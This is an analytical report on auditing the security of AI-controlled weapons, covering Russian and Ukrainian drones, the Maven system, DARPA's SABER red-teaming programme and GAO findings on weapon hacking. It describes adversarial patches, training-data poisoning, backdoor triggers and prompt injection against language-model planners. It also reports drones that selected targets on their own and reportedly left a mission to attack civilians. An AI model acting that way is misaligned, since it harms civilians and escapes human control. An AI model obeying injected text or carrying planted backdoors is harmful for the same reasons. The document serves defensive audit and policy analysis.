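# Independent security audits of AI-controlled weapons: access, legal authority, secrecy and arms control

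## AI-controlled weapons and the idea of auditing them

An AI-controlled weapon uses a trained model (software that has learned its task from examples) to perform a critical function such as navigating, recognising targets or selecting them. A human may or may not approve each strike. A security audit examines a system against a stated standard and reports a judgement on how well it resists attack. Companies routinely hire outsiders to examine their computer systems, but it is much less clear whether outsiders can examine AI-controlled weapons, and whether governments would hold such weapons back because of the findings. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and its Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War.

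AI-controlled weapons are already common. In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision that Ukrainian forces use to strike targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make AI-enabled drones.

### A drone and its parts

The Russian V2U is a small winged drone with two versions. The strike version is a loitering munition, which searches for a target and then crashes into it, and it carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. The reconnaissance version has extra batteries in place of the warhead and a parachute for landing. Most public information about the V2U comes from Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted drones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, collected their findings in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

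The drone's sensors include a camera and a laser altimeter, which measures height above the ground. The camera feeds a small commercial computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which reportedly runs a trained copy of YOLOv5, a freely available vision model. For each video frame, this type of model produces a list of boxes, each with a category such as "vehicle" and a confidence score. Other software lets the drone fly low without GPS by following the terrain, and keeps six or seven drones in formation, possibly by recognising markings on their wings. CSIS says the drone recognises targets by contrast, shape and motion rather than by identifying what they are. That fits poorly with YOLOv5, which sorts objects into categories. An auditor would want to find out early how the drone selects targets, because a lawyer can review a list of target categories but would find it hard to assess a preference for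 moving objects that stand out.

The data link has changed the most. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried LTE modems, which connect to a mobile phone network, so an operator could have had some contact with them in flight. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link. A human still prepares and launches the drone, but after that nobody can call it back, and a jammer has no control signal to block.

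Little is publicly known about how the V2U's makers update its model. Another Russian product, Mushtra-E, gives an idea of the process. It takes in imagery from the user's own aircraft, checks it, retrains the vision model and sends the new version back into service. The Ukrainian ministry gives drone companies access to 5 million labelled battlefield frames for training. The AI pipeline consists of the sensors, the training data, the weights (the numbers a model learns), the software and the links that deliver updates. An attacker might interfere with any of these, so removing the modem blocks only one route of attack.

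### Steering, proposing and selecting

In most AI-enabled drones, the AI only steers. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains that with last-mile targeting, a pilot picks an object in the video picture and the drone keeps heading for it even after jamming breaks the connection. One Ukrainian company sells a vision module for about $70. Its founder says the hit rate rose from 20% to 80% in one brigade, though this figure is preliminary. Russia's cheap Molniya drone has a similar function as standard, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. According to CSIS, the Molniya's basic software follows a moving shape with strong contrast and cannot tell whether it is a tank or a bus.

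Other systems propose targets. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built around Palantir software, runs vision models over satellite and drone video and draws a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects one, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That averages roughly one target every minute and a half, but many people work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at each target. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons.

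Maven doesn't fire anything itself, so counting it as an AI-controlled weapon is a choice. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) make the same choice in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They want extra oversight wherever machine learning is necessary to a military system and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises. This seems right for security purposes, because someone who can corrupt the boxes on the screen can misdirect a strike without touching the missile.

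The last group selects and engages targets. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone that operators had programmed to fly to a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian experts and officials said the drone chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, on its own (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The drones used in attacks like this one had no antennas and carried an unencrypted Jetson Orin computer, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code showing which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise.

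The evidence for this case is good but one-sided, since it all comes through Ukrainian officials and specialists. *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article by the Russian news site Meduza, notes that the article has no picture of the fatal drone's wreckage; reporters photographed the computers from two others. One Ukrainian drone expert gave a more modest description than the headlines, calling the weapon "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Investigators nevertheless identified these drones as Molniyas, a cheap type whose ordinary version only follows whatever the pilot clicked on. Their different computer and software put them in a different group from the ordinary version.

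US policy sorts weapons by the human's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the classes in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected.
- A human-supervised weapon engages targets while operators monitor it and can halt it.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention.

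A last-mile drone belongs in the first class, and a V2U without a modem appears to belong in the third. But the labels are hard to apply consistently. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the same loitering munition may need human authorisation on one mission and not on the next. CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" in one publication, while its *Defining Autonomy* holds that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, with Russia closest. *Defining Autonomy* uses a stricter standard, under which a drone receives only a goal, then plans its route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. A V2U could fall short of that and still meet the Pentagon's definition.

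The V2U's combat record does not resolve this either. In May 2025, a group of seven reportedly left their planned mission, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

### What each kind of test would do to the drone

If a government owned a drone like the V2U and let testers attack it, what the government learned would depend on the type of test.

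A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope and time. The testers might get two weeks with the mission-planning laptop, the modem and the update server, and would then list the ways in they found. A red team imitates a particular enemy. It might play an electronic-warfare unit that has captured one drone intact and wants to make the next ten miss, and it would report how far that enemy got. The Pentagon's definition of its cyber red teams also centres on imitating a potential adversary's attack capabilities, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov.

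A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report in listed systems. The government would probably list the update server but not the armed drone. Because a bounty pays only for flaws found, a lack of valid reports could mean that the system is secure or that no skilled researcher examined it.

In an operational test of an armed drone, ordinary soldiers fly it at a range in rain, under jamming and among decoys, while evaluators count its correct and mistaken hits. In the United States, a Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees such trials before full production or fielding and reports to the Secretary and to Congress. The trial can include attacks on the weapon's computers, but it mainly tests whether a normal crew can do its job with the weapon.

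An audit must judge an AI-controlled weapon against a standard. For a drone, the standard might require that it refuse any update without a valid digital signature, and that its vision model stay under a stated error rate when someone tampers with the scene. The auditor can use evidence from any of the other tests, as well as from documents and interviews. A minister should be able to learn from an audit whether the drone is fit to field, which a list of penetration test findings does not establish. This is only possible if somebody has written the standard. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found in 2025 that no binding standards governed how militaries design, validate or deploy these systems, and that existing certification procedures offered little clarity on measures specific to AI.

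### What a "certified hacker" has shown

The phrase "certified hacker" covers several credentials, not all of which are held by individuals. Two of the best known that are held by individuals are the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) and the Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH). OSCP candidates spend almost 24 hours breaking into computers on a practice network and then write a report on how they did it. The CEH requires only a multiple-choice exam, with an optional practical one, so it is mostly evidence that the holder knows the methods and vocabulary.

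Companies can hold credentials too. CREST, a non-profit body that began in Britain, accredits testing firms after reviewing their procedures, how they handle clients' data and the competence of their staff. Under the CHECK scheme, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre approves firms to test government systems, using staff with recognised qualifications and security clearances. Either credential shows a buyer that the firm works in an orderly way and that its staff have passed exams in conventional testing.

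In the US military, certification applies to the team that does the testing, and the National Security Agency grants it. A Department of Defense instruction of January 2024 assigns processes for validating the skills and qualifications of the Pentagon's cyber red teams. Nextgov's *Pentagon's cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) describes their job as assessing and exposing vulnerabilities on internal networks. Certification attests that a team can imitate an attacker on live military networks without wrecking them.

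None of these credentials shows that the holder can attack a machine-learning model. The exams and accreditations developed around networks, operating systems and web applications, where an attacker succeeds by taking control of a computer or reaching restricted data. An attacker can make the drone's vision model misread a scene without doing either. The software on board runs as written, but the drone flies at the wrong object. To demonstrate such an attack, a tester needs to understand how the model learned and measure how often the attack works from different heights, angles and distances. Recent editions of the CEH include material on AI, but passing a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence that someone can do this work outdoors.

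The shortage goes beyond certificates. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said there was no well-developed way to assess deployed battlefield AI for vulnerabilities under operational conditions. Most demonstrated attacks had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA planned a 24-month programme, SABER, to build an AI red team that could serve as a model and try it on autonomous ground and air systems. A competent audit team would need AI specialists as well as conventional hackers, who could test the example drone's modem, planning software and update server.

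### Who counts as independent

Even a skilled auditor is no help if the weapon's owner controls the result. An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who can stop the test, and who receives the report.

A security firm that the drone's manufacturer picks, pays and can dismiss, and that reports only to the manufacturer, is outside the company but depends on it in all four respects. Bug-bounty hunters are more independent in the first respect, since they largely choose themselves, but the owner still decides which systems are included, pays the rewards, can close the programme and reads the reports. A Pentagon red team is independent of the manufacturer but much less so of the Pentagon, which is the customer. The operational test office is also part of the Pentagon, but its reports go to Congress as well, so it is more independent in the fourth respect than many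 private firms. Independence is a matter of degree, and an auditor's being a civilian or a private company doesn't establish it in any of the four respects.

### The argument in five premises

The case for independent audits as a restraint on AI-controlled weapons rests on five premises:

1. The weapons have security flaws that testers can find.
2. Auditors can get enough access to find them.
3. Someone has the legal power to demand the test, or at least the permission to carry it out.
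4. The findings reach the people who decide about the weapon, in spite of secrecy.
5. Those people then hold back, by delaying the weapon, limiting its use or giving it up.

All five premises have to hold. If each held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about one case in six. In practice they are linked. For example, a law that orders an audit could also guarantee the auditor access and specify who must receive the report, which would settle much of premises 2, 3 and 4.

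No such law could settle the fifth, which is what officials would do if an audit found a flaw. They might delay the drone, or they might fix the flaw and field the drone with more confidence than before.

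## The flaws an AI weapon can have and what a test can prove

The case for audits starts from the premise that AI-controlled weapons have security flaws that testers can find. Researchers have found such flaws in civilian drones, including some drones that were in flight. It is less clear how far those results apply to a weapon in the field, or what a government learns when testers attack its weapon and the attacks fail.

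### Ordinary software and sensors

A drone like the V2U relies mostly on ordinary computing. An operator plans the mission on a laptop, a server sends out software updates, and the drone's own computer runs an operating system and many third-party libraries. These parts can have familiar flaws, including weak passwords, unpatched programs and updates that the drone accepts without checking who sent them. An attacker who exploited one of these flaws could change the coordinates, ground the fleet or replace the vision model.

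These may also be the flaws that matter most. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee report advising the US Air Force, concluded that conventional threats to software and networks often outweigh the new ones AI brings. An attacker usually has to break into a system before tampering with a model. Conventional hackers, with the credentials they already hold, could therefore find a large share of the drone's flaws.

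An attacker who disturbs a sensor leaves the software and the model intact, and both then work correctly on bad data. *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to disturb the stabilised camera of a drone tracking an object, so that the drone follows a different object. The researchers tried it on an industrial drone whose software they could not inspect, and the drone switched targets in 60% of the in-flight trials. They attributed the failed attacks to noise in the real environment rather than to any resistance in the drone. A strike drone with the same weakness could hit the wrong target.

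### Flaws of the model

The vision model can make mistakes even when the software and sensors work correctly. An adversarial input is something in the scene or signal that makes the model misread it. The right pattern on a vehicle's roof might make the model miss a truck or label a bus as a military vehicle. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites an experiment in which a patch in the background, rather than on the target, suppressed detection.

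An attacker can poison a model during training by slipping altered images into its training data, perhaps through the battlefield footage that keeps arriving for retraining. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals for the agency's red-teaming programme, gives the example of a poisoned model that performs badly in one environment but well on test ranges, so a drone using it could pass its operational test.

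A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a drone might recognise tanks correctly until a certain marking comes into view, and then ignore them. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, and the drone's results without the trigger would not reveal it.

Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the drone unchanged but can then practise attacks on an exact copy of the model. This is especially a problem for weapons that fly into enemy territory and sometimes fail to explode. Anyone who recovered an unencrypted computer like those in the drones used in the Zaporizhzhia attacks could presumably copy the model. The National Academies committee warned that even without the weights, an attacker with limited access can work out some of a model's training data by querying it many times.

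A capable enemy would combine these flaws, for instance by breaking into the update server to install a model with a backdoor. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work had been "overly focused on the model" when sensors, data pipelines and links were vulnerable too. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes much the same complaint about commercial AI. If separate teams examined the network and the model and never spoke to each other, the audit could miss the update-server attack.

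### When a language model advises or commands

The drone's vision model only sorts pictures, but a language model could be used elsewhere in the system to summarise intelligence for a commander or turn an order into tasks for a group of drones. That would give an attacker another way to interfere, because language models don't reliably separate the material they read from the instructions they follow. In an attack called prompt injection, a model can treat a sentence in an intercepted message or captured document as a command.

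The failures worth testing for are also different in an AI weapon than in a chatbot. Chatbot tests mostly look for harmful text, such as abuse or misinformation, and a language model could pass all of them and still send drones to the wrong village. *RedPhys* (2026) presents a platform for attacking models that plan and act in the physical world. It tests whether they wrongly predict what an action will do, misjudge whether a task has succeeded, or make faulty plans.

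Backdoors are harder to deal with in a large language model than in a small vision model. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government pay expert teams to try to compromise the leading AI companies' models, as a way of addressing backdoors and "secret loyalties". But it reports uncertainty about how to red team the poisoning of pre-training data, the huge body of text from which such a model first learns. A defence ministry that adapts a commercial language model would face the same uncertainty, because it didn't collect the text and probably can't inspect it.

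*AI Integrity* also proposes a way to test the attacks that teams do know how to stage. The red team would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time in the first rounds, then lose these advantages in later rounds. The attacks would run on replicas of the training system so that a successful one would not corrupt the real model.

A language model with authority to act can do more damage than one that only advises. The US Army wants AI agents that watch its network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army official who worries that if the agents are themselves vulnerable, "that just made it worse". These agents defend networks and are not weapons, but the worry applies more strongly to an agent that commands drones. A corrupted planner could misdirect a whole operation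 with orders that pass each drone's checks, whereas a corrupted vision model misdirects the drones that carry it, one strike at a time.

Keeping a human in charge of the final decision might help, but the National Academies committee found in 2023 that the effects of such attacks on people and AI working together were not well understood. Unlike Maven's yellow boxes, a language model can give a plausible reason for its bad advice. Few test results for language models in weapons are public, so most of this assessment is based on how the models behave in other uses.

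### Why laboratory attacks can fail outdoors

In a typical laboratory attack on a vision model, researchers use the model's weights to compute a pattern that makes that model fail, then feed it in as a clean digital image. Outdoors, the attacker has to print the pattern, which may cover only a handful of pixels when a drone sees it from a few hundred metres up. Changing sunlight, glare, an unexpected angle of approach and the camera's own processing also alter how the pattern looks. The attacker may also know nothing about the model. DARPA describes the published success rates as an upper bound, and calls it an open question whether attacks reach that bound in practice.

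The most careful evidence on this comes from cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published attacks that hide road signs from cameras and tried them on four commercial car models whose software they could not see. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack method, stand-in model and car they tested, two worked every time and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But an enemy who could test all 30 would use only the two that worked.

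Part of the explanation is that these cars have a memory, separate from the vision model, that keeps a detected sign until the car has driven past it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works half the time at each, hiding the sign succeeds in about one pass in a thousand, while a fake sign is detected in all but about one in a thousand. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks that had appeared to succeed roughly 50% to 90% of the time succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even with full knowledge of the model.

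The same arithmetic might apply to a strike drone that commits to the first tank it detects. Such a drone would be hard to hide from but easy to fool with a decoy. The auditor would need to test the drone's whole decision process, because testing the vision model alone could overstate the danger of missing a real tank and understate the danger of attacking a decoy.

Drones have done worse than cars in the published trials. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person. The person carries a printed pattern that makes the drone come too close, so that it crashes or the person can net it. When the researchers knew the tracking model, their best patterns worked every time, although for safety somebody carried the drone instead of flying it.

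The next test used three consumer drones with unknown software, each flown ten times. A DJI Mini 4 Pro came within range of a net gun in 60% of flights and never crashed. Two lighter drones, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Only one of the patterns worked on these products. The pattern that did best against known models also did poorly against other models, so an attacker may have to choose between a pattern that is strong against one drone and one that has some chance against many.

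*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* reviews conflicting results for patterns viewed from high above, which is closer to the V2U's situation. One team put patches on and near cars and found that the attack carried over to the physical world. Another concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work suggested, and a third reported a large gap between digital and physical results.

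The National Academies committee judged that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, because ordinary security measures would keep the attacker out. But it noted that attackers can develop a pattern on an accessible model and transfer it to the real target, or manipulate the scene without any access. The wreckage in Ukraine suggests a further qualification. The committee was considering systems protected by Air Force security, and a cheap drone with an unencrypted computer has no such protection once it lands where someone else can recover it.

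### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed methods for evaluating attacks on vision and autonomy models, according to *White paper* (2026), a survey of civilian research that armed forces could adopt. SABER carries out such attacks in the field on complete vehicles because the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*.

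The 24 months consist of four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises and two months for writing up. In each exercise, the red team attacks the vehicle for about a week in each of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The month 1 trial uses only existing tools, to set a baseline, and the later trials use tools that SABER's contractors have built in the meantime.

In the first exercise, a ground vehicle drives itself to a destination and the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, drones with rotors fly missions such as reconnaissance or strike, and the red team tries to make them fail more often. The Pentagon could field both systems within one to three years. The exercises include a working pipeline for retraining the models, so the red team can try to poison the training data as well as attack the vehicle.

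The red team starts with no passwords, no model weights and no ready-made way in, which makes SABER much more realistic than most laboratory work. But according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will get general information about the vehicle beforehand, and the trials will compare several levels of inside knowledge, from full access to almost none. That comparison could be SABER's most useful product, since it would measure how much an enemy gains from capturing a drone.

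SABER covers only attacks that work through the AI, so hacking directly into the steering is out of scope, although an enemy would be willing to attack that way. It concentrates on models that classify or control and excludes language models. It aims to find weaknesses, not develop defences, though the red team will share what it learns with the vehicle's operators.

DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

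ARTE = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so P = 0.8 means the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, on a scale from zero to one, and the θs are weights that set how much each counts. A higher score means a better attack. DARPA wants the score to rise above the baseline by 10% in month 3, 20% in month 6 and 40% in month 9.

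The score can rise without the attack doing any more damage. If the three terms have equal weight, an attack with P = 0.8, T = 0.6 and C = 0.7 scores about 1.43. If the red team then cuts T to 0.3 and C to 0.4, the score rises 40% to 2.0, but the vehicle still keeps 80% of its speed. The formula makes sense for judging a red team, because cheap, quick attacks are more worrying than slow, expensive ones. An official who wants to know how secure the vehicle is should ask for P by itself.

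The work began in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract to 1 February, and in May Kitware (2026), a computer vision software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Kitware leads the development of physical-world attacks. If the 24 months started on 1 February, the ground vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, with trials in June, August and November 2026 and in February 2027, and the drone exercise runs from March to November 2027. No results appear to be public, and they may never be, because contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

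### What a clean test proves

Suppose the testers fly the drone 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of no failures in n flights is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so for 300 flights p is about 1%. If the drone failed more than 1% of the time, fewer than one in twenty such test series would have no failures. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

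A 1% failure rate would still mean 22 failures among the 2,200 or so Molniya-2 drones that Russia reportedly launched in a single month. Small tests prove very little. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed in ten flights under the *FlyTrap* attack, but that result is compatible with a crash rate as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 30%.) If a drone flew ten missions a day for a week without failing, the upper limit would be about 4%.

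The flights also have to be independent. Three hundred video frames from a single flight share the same weather, light and target, so they count as far fewer than 300 trials.

Above all, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three hundred flights over dry grassland in June provide little evidence of how a drone will perform in snow, and flights without an attacker provide no evidence of how it will perform under attack. *White paper* makes the same point about models that developers have validated only under normal conditions. Good testers can vary the weather and the terrain, but an enemy will look for the one condition that makes the drone fail rather than pick conditions at random.

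Random testing can easily miss a backdoor that the attacker who planted it can trigger in one try. If exactly one of 10,000 possible triggers works, and all of them seem equally likely to the testers, then trying 300 different triggers at random gives the testers a 3% chance of finding it.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of having found the one trigger in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
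| 30 | about 10% | 0.3% |
| 300 | about 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 30% |
| 9,500 | about 0.03% | 95% |

The two results are consistent. With random triggers, the drone fails once in 10,000 tries, which is below 1%, so the statistical claim is true, but it doesn't predict what the attacker will do. Assuming only 10,000 possible triggers is also generous to the tester. If a trigger can be any combination of shape, colour, size and position, there are far more possibilities, and the National Academies committee called testing all of them "intractable".

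Skilled testers would use what they know about the model to search for likely triggers, and more access would help them. They would be more likely to find a trigger this way than by trying triggers at random. But if they found none, no formula could convert that result into a failure rate, because it depends on how good the testers were and how long they looked. An audit should therefore report its random trials and its deliberate attacks separately. Otherwise, a reader could easily mistake the bound on the failure rate from the random trials for a conclusion about deliberate attacks.

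One repeatable attack is enough to show that a weapon is insecure, but an audit cannot show that it is secure. Mathematical proof can go further on narrow points. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small piece of software never accepts an unsigned update if the attacker hasn't stolen the signing key. For some vision models, "certified" defences guarantee a limit on the error that a disturbance of a given size can cause. Xie and colleagues knew of no such defence for the tracking models they attacked. None of these proofs covers an entire drone.

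The committee proposed making backdoors hard to plant and adding a monitor that checks the model for odd behaviour during a mission. Testers can check the monitor by planting a backdoor and seeing whether the alarm goes off. A drone with no modem couldn't send the alarm to anyone, so the monitor would have to call off the strike by itself. The auditor would then have to test whether an enemy could trigger the monitor on purpose.

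### What retraining does to an old result

All of these results come from testing one version of the model. Retraining changes the weights, so the new version can fail where the old one didn't. The 300 clean flights support a claim about the new version only if more testing shows that the two behave alike. Retraining may or may not remove a known flaw, and the new data may introduce a backdoor.

Findings about the rest of the drone stay valid longer than findings about its AI model. For example, changing the model doesn't fix a weak password on the update server.

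Retraining is also the usual repair for a flaw in the model. Developers add examples of the attack to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. According to the National Academies committee, defences of this kind do not work against novel attacks, and ordinary performance often drops as resistance improves. So when an auditor finds a serious flaw in the vision model, the fix produces a different model, and the original audit does not cover the one the soldiers are now using.

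Rapid retraining makes this worse. Russia's Mushtra-E system is meant to shorten the retraining cycle. In the United States, Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that the self-driving off-road vehicles in the RACER programme can be retrained rapidly, while earlier generations often needed weeks. The committee also saw a security risk in this. A model retrained on footage from the front learns partly from scenes that the enemy has arranged, so the enemy could steer it over time.

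At ten flights a day, 300 flights take a month. If the drone's makers retrain the model every week, the fleet will be using a model about four versions newer than the one tested by the time the testers finish. Simulation would be faster, but it raises the same doubts as laboratory results. The government could instead freeze the model until the audit is over, but its soldiers would then spend a month flying drones with a model that was not trained on the enemy's newest camouflage.

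## What testers have found in weapons so far

The public knows about security flaws in real weapons mainly from tests that the Pentagon ran or permitted. Testers broke in during most of those tests, often with simple methods. But they attacked ordinary software, and hardly any published test of a real weapon involves a trained model.

### The Pentagon's own tests, 2012 to 2017

The broadest evidence is in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO staff read reports of security tests that Pentagon teams had carried out on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, but did no hacking themselves. They also interviewed the military test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine offices that manage major weapons programmes.

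Nearly all the major weapons that went through operational tests in those years had "mission-critical" flaws, which an enemy could use to stop the weapon from doing its job. In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up passwords on the internet, because the weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password. One team could watch and manipulate what operators saw on their screens, and another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

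A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time it takes to break into a system is a poor measure of its security. A determined enemy can spend months or years on a system, so it hardly matters whether a password takes hours or days to crack. Break-in times are better evidence of how little skill the attacks required. In some cases, parts of a system shut down when testers only scanned it, a basic first step for any attacker. One team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan.

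The people operating the weapons seldom noticed the testers. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. One system's alarm correctly detected the testers, but it was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it. When testers rebooted another system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. The same could easily happen with a vision model, which makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. If a drone occasionally picked the wrong truck, its crew would have little reason to suspect that an enemy had caused the latest error.

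Some weapons did better than others. One kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders", the Pentagon's term for people who can physically reach a system but aren't authorized to use it. A drone that comes down on enemy territory is most likely to be attacked by near-siders.

Developers often didn't fix the flaws that testers found. One team found that a weapon's developers had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the team used the old flaws to take control of the weapon again. Programme officials said they had identified a solution but that, for some reason, nobody had put it in place, and they blamed the contractor.

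### How much the Pentagon's tests missed

GAO concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and outside events cut one short at 41 hours. With so little time, testers took the easiest way in and left other routes unexplored. One team also had no permission to attack the contractor's corporate network that its weapon relied on. Another could not attack through classified networks, and others had to simulate the weapon's links to the outside world.

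Some programme officials had the opposite complaint, that the results were unrealistic because testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from the NSA and the test organisations disagreed, saying that real enemies have more time and money than a test team and that the extra information makes up for some of the difference.

The testers' argument is stronger, at least when the enemy is a capable state that can spend years spying on a weapon. But the programme officials have a point about what such a test measures. A team that starts with the design documents and gets in within a day has shown that the flaw exists, but not how long an enemy without the documents would need to find it.

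Many officials told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a security test. Officials at one agency could only list the protections they had installed and had no test results. Cristina Chaplain of GAO blamed part of this confidence on military secrecy. She told The Intercept (2018) that people considered isolated weapons "almost secure just by virtue of that". Anyone reasoning this way would wrongly judge a V2U drone without a modem to be secure.

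GAO's review named no weapons, so readers cannot tell whether any of them contained a trained model. Developers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons reached troops. The testers worked for the Pentagon, so the review provides little evidence of what outsiders could find. But GAO, which read the testers' findings, does not answer to the Pentagon, and it reported to the Senate committee that had asked for the review. An outside body can therefore add some independence without testing the weapon itself, provided it can read what the insiders found.

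### What GAO found later

In GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), officials cited progress, including better access to experts, and GAO found that the Pentagon was doing more security testing. The problems were now in the contracts, which GAO examined for five programmes: a radar, an anti-jamming device, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. According to Defense Daily, three of the five contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. None had acceptance criteria for cybersecurity, which are conditions a product must meet before the government accepts it.

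GAO pointed out that a contractor is responsible only for what the contract says. If testers broke into the missile, the manufacturer could reply that it had delivered what the government ordered, and the government would probably have to pay extra for the repair. These contracts also contained no standard for an auditor to judge the weapon against.

More recent GAO work looks at the pace of testing in general rather than security. A GAO report of 30 June 2026, covered in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), found that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the operational test office, which is supposed to catch problems before weapons reach troops. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of weapons on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. The pressure for speed is unlikely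 to ease, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published a month later, found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver new technology quickly and within budget.

### Hack the Pentagon

The Pentagon began inviting outsiders to attack its systems in 2016. Its Defense Digital Service, staffed mostly by private-sector technologists on short tours, organised large hacking contests such as Hack the Pentagon and Hack the Air Force. Almost anybody could enter, but the only targets were public, such as websites and apps, according to Marks (2019) in *The Cybersecurity 202*.

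Shortly afterwards, the service opened more sensitive systems to smaller groups of vetted hackers who signed nondisclosure agreements. It had run about a dozen of these closed contests by August 2019. In October 2018, the Pentagon also expanded the programme by awarding $34 million to three companies that organise outside testing, HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Synack.

The closed contests lost some of the benefit of a bug bounty, which works partly because thousands of strangers will try things that a small team would never think of. As the targets became more sensitive, the Pentagon let in fewer people, and they could say less about what they found. The largest crowds tested the public websites, which had the least to do with weapons.

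### Seven hackers and an F-15 device

The best-documented case of outsiders testing part of a real weapon involves the F-15 fighter's Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station (TADS). This metal box collects data from the jet's video cameras and other sensors during flight.

In November 2018, vetted American hackers from outside the military attacked the system without touching the hardware. They found 22 software flaws, according to *US military swoops into DEF CON seeking a few good hackers* (Thomson, 2019).

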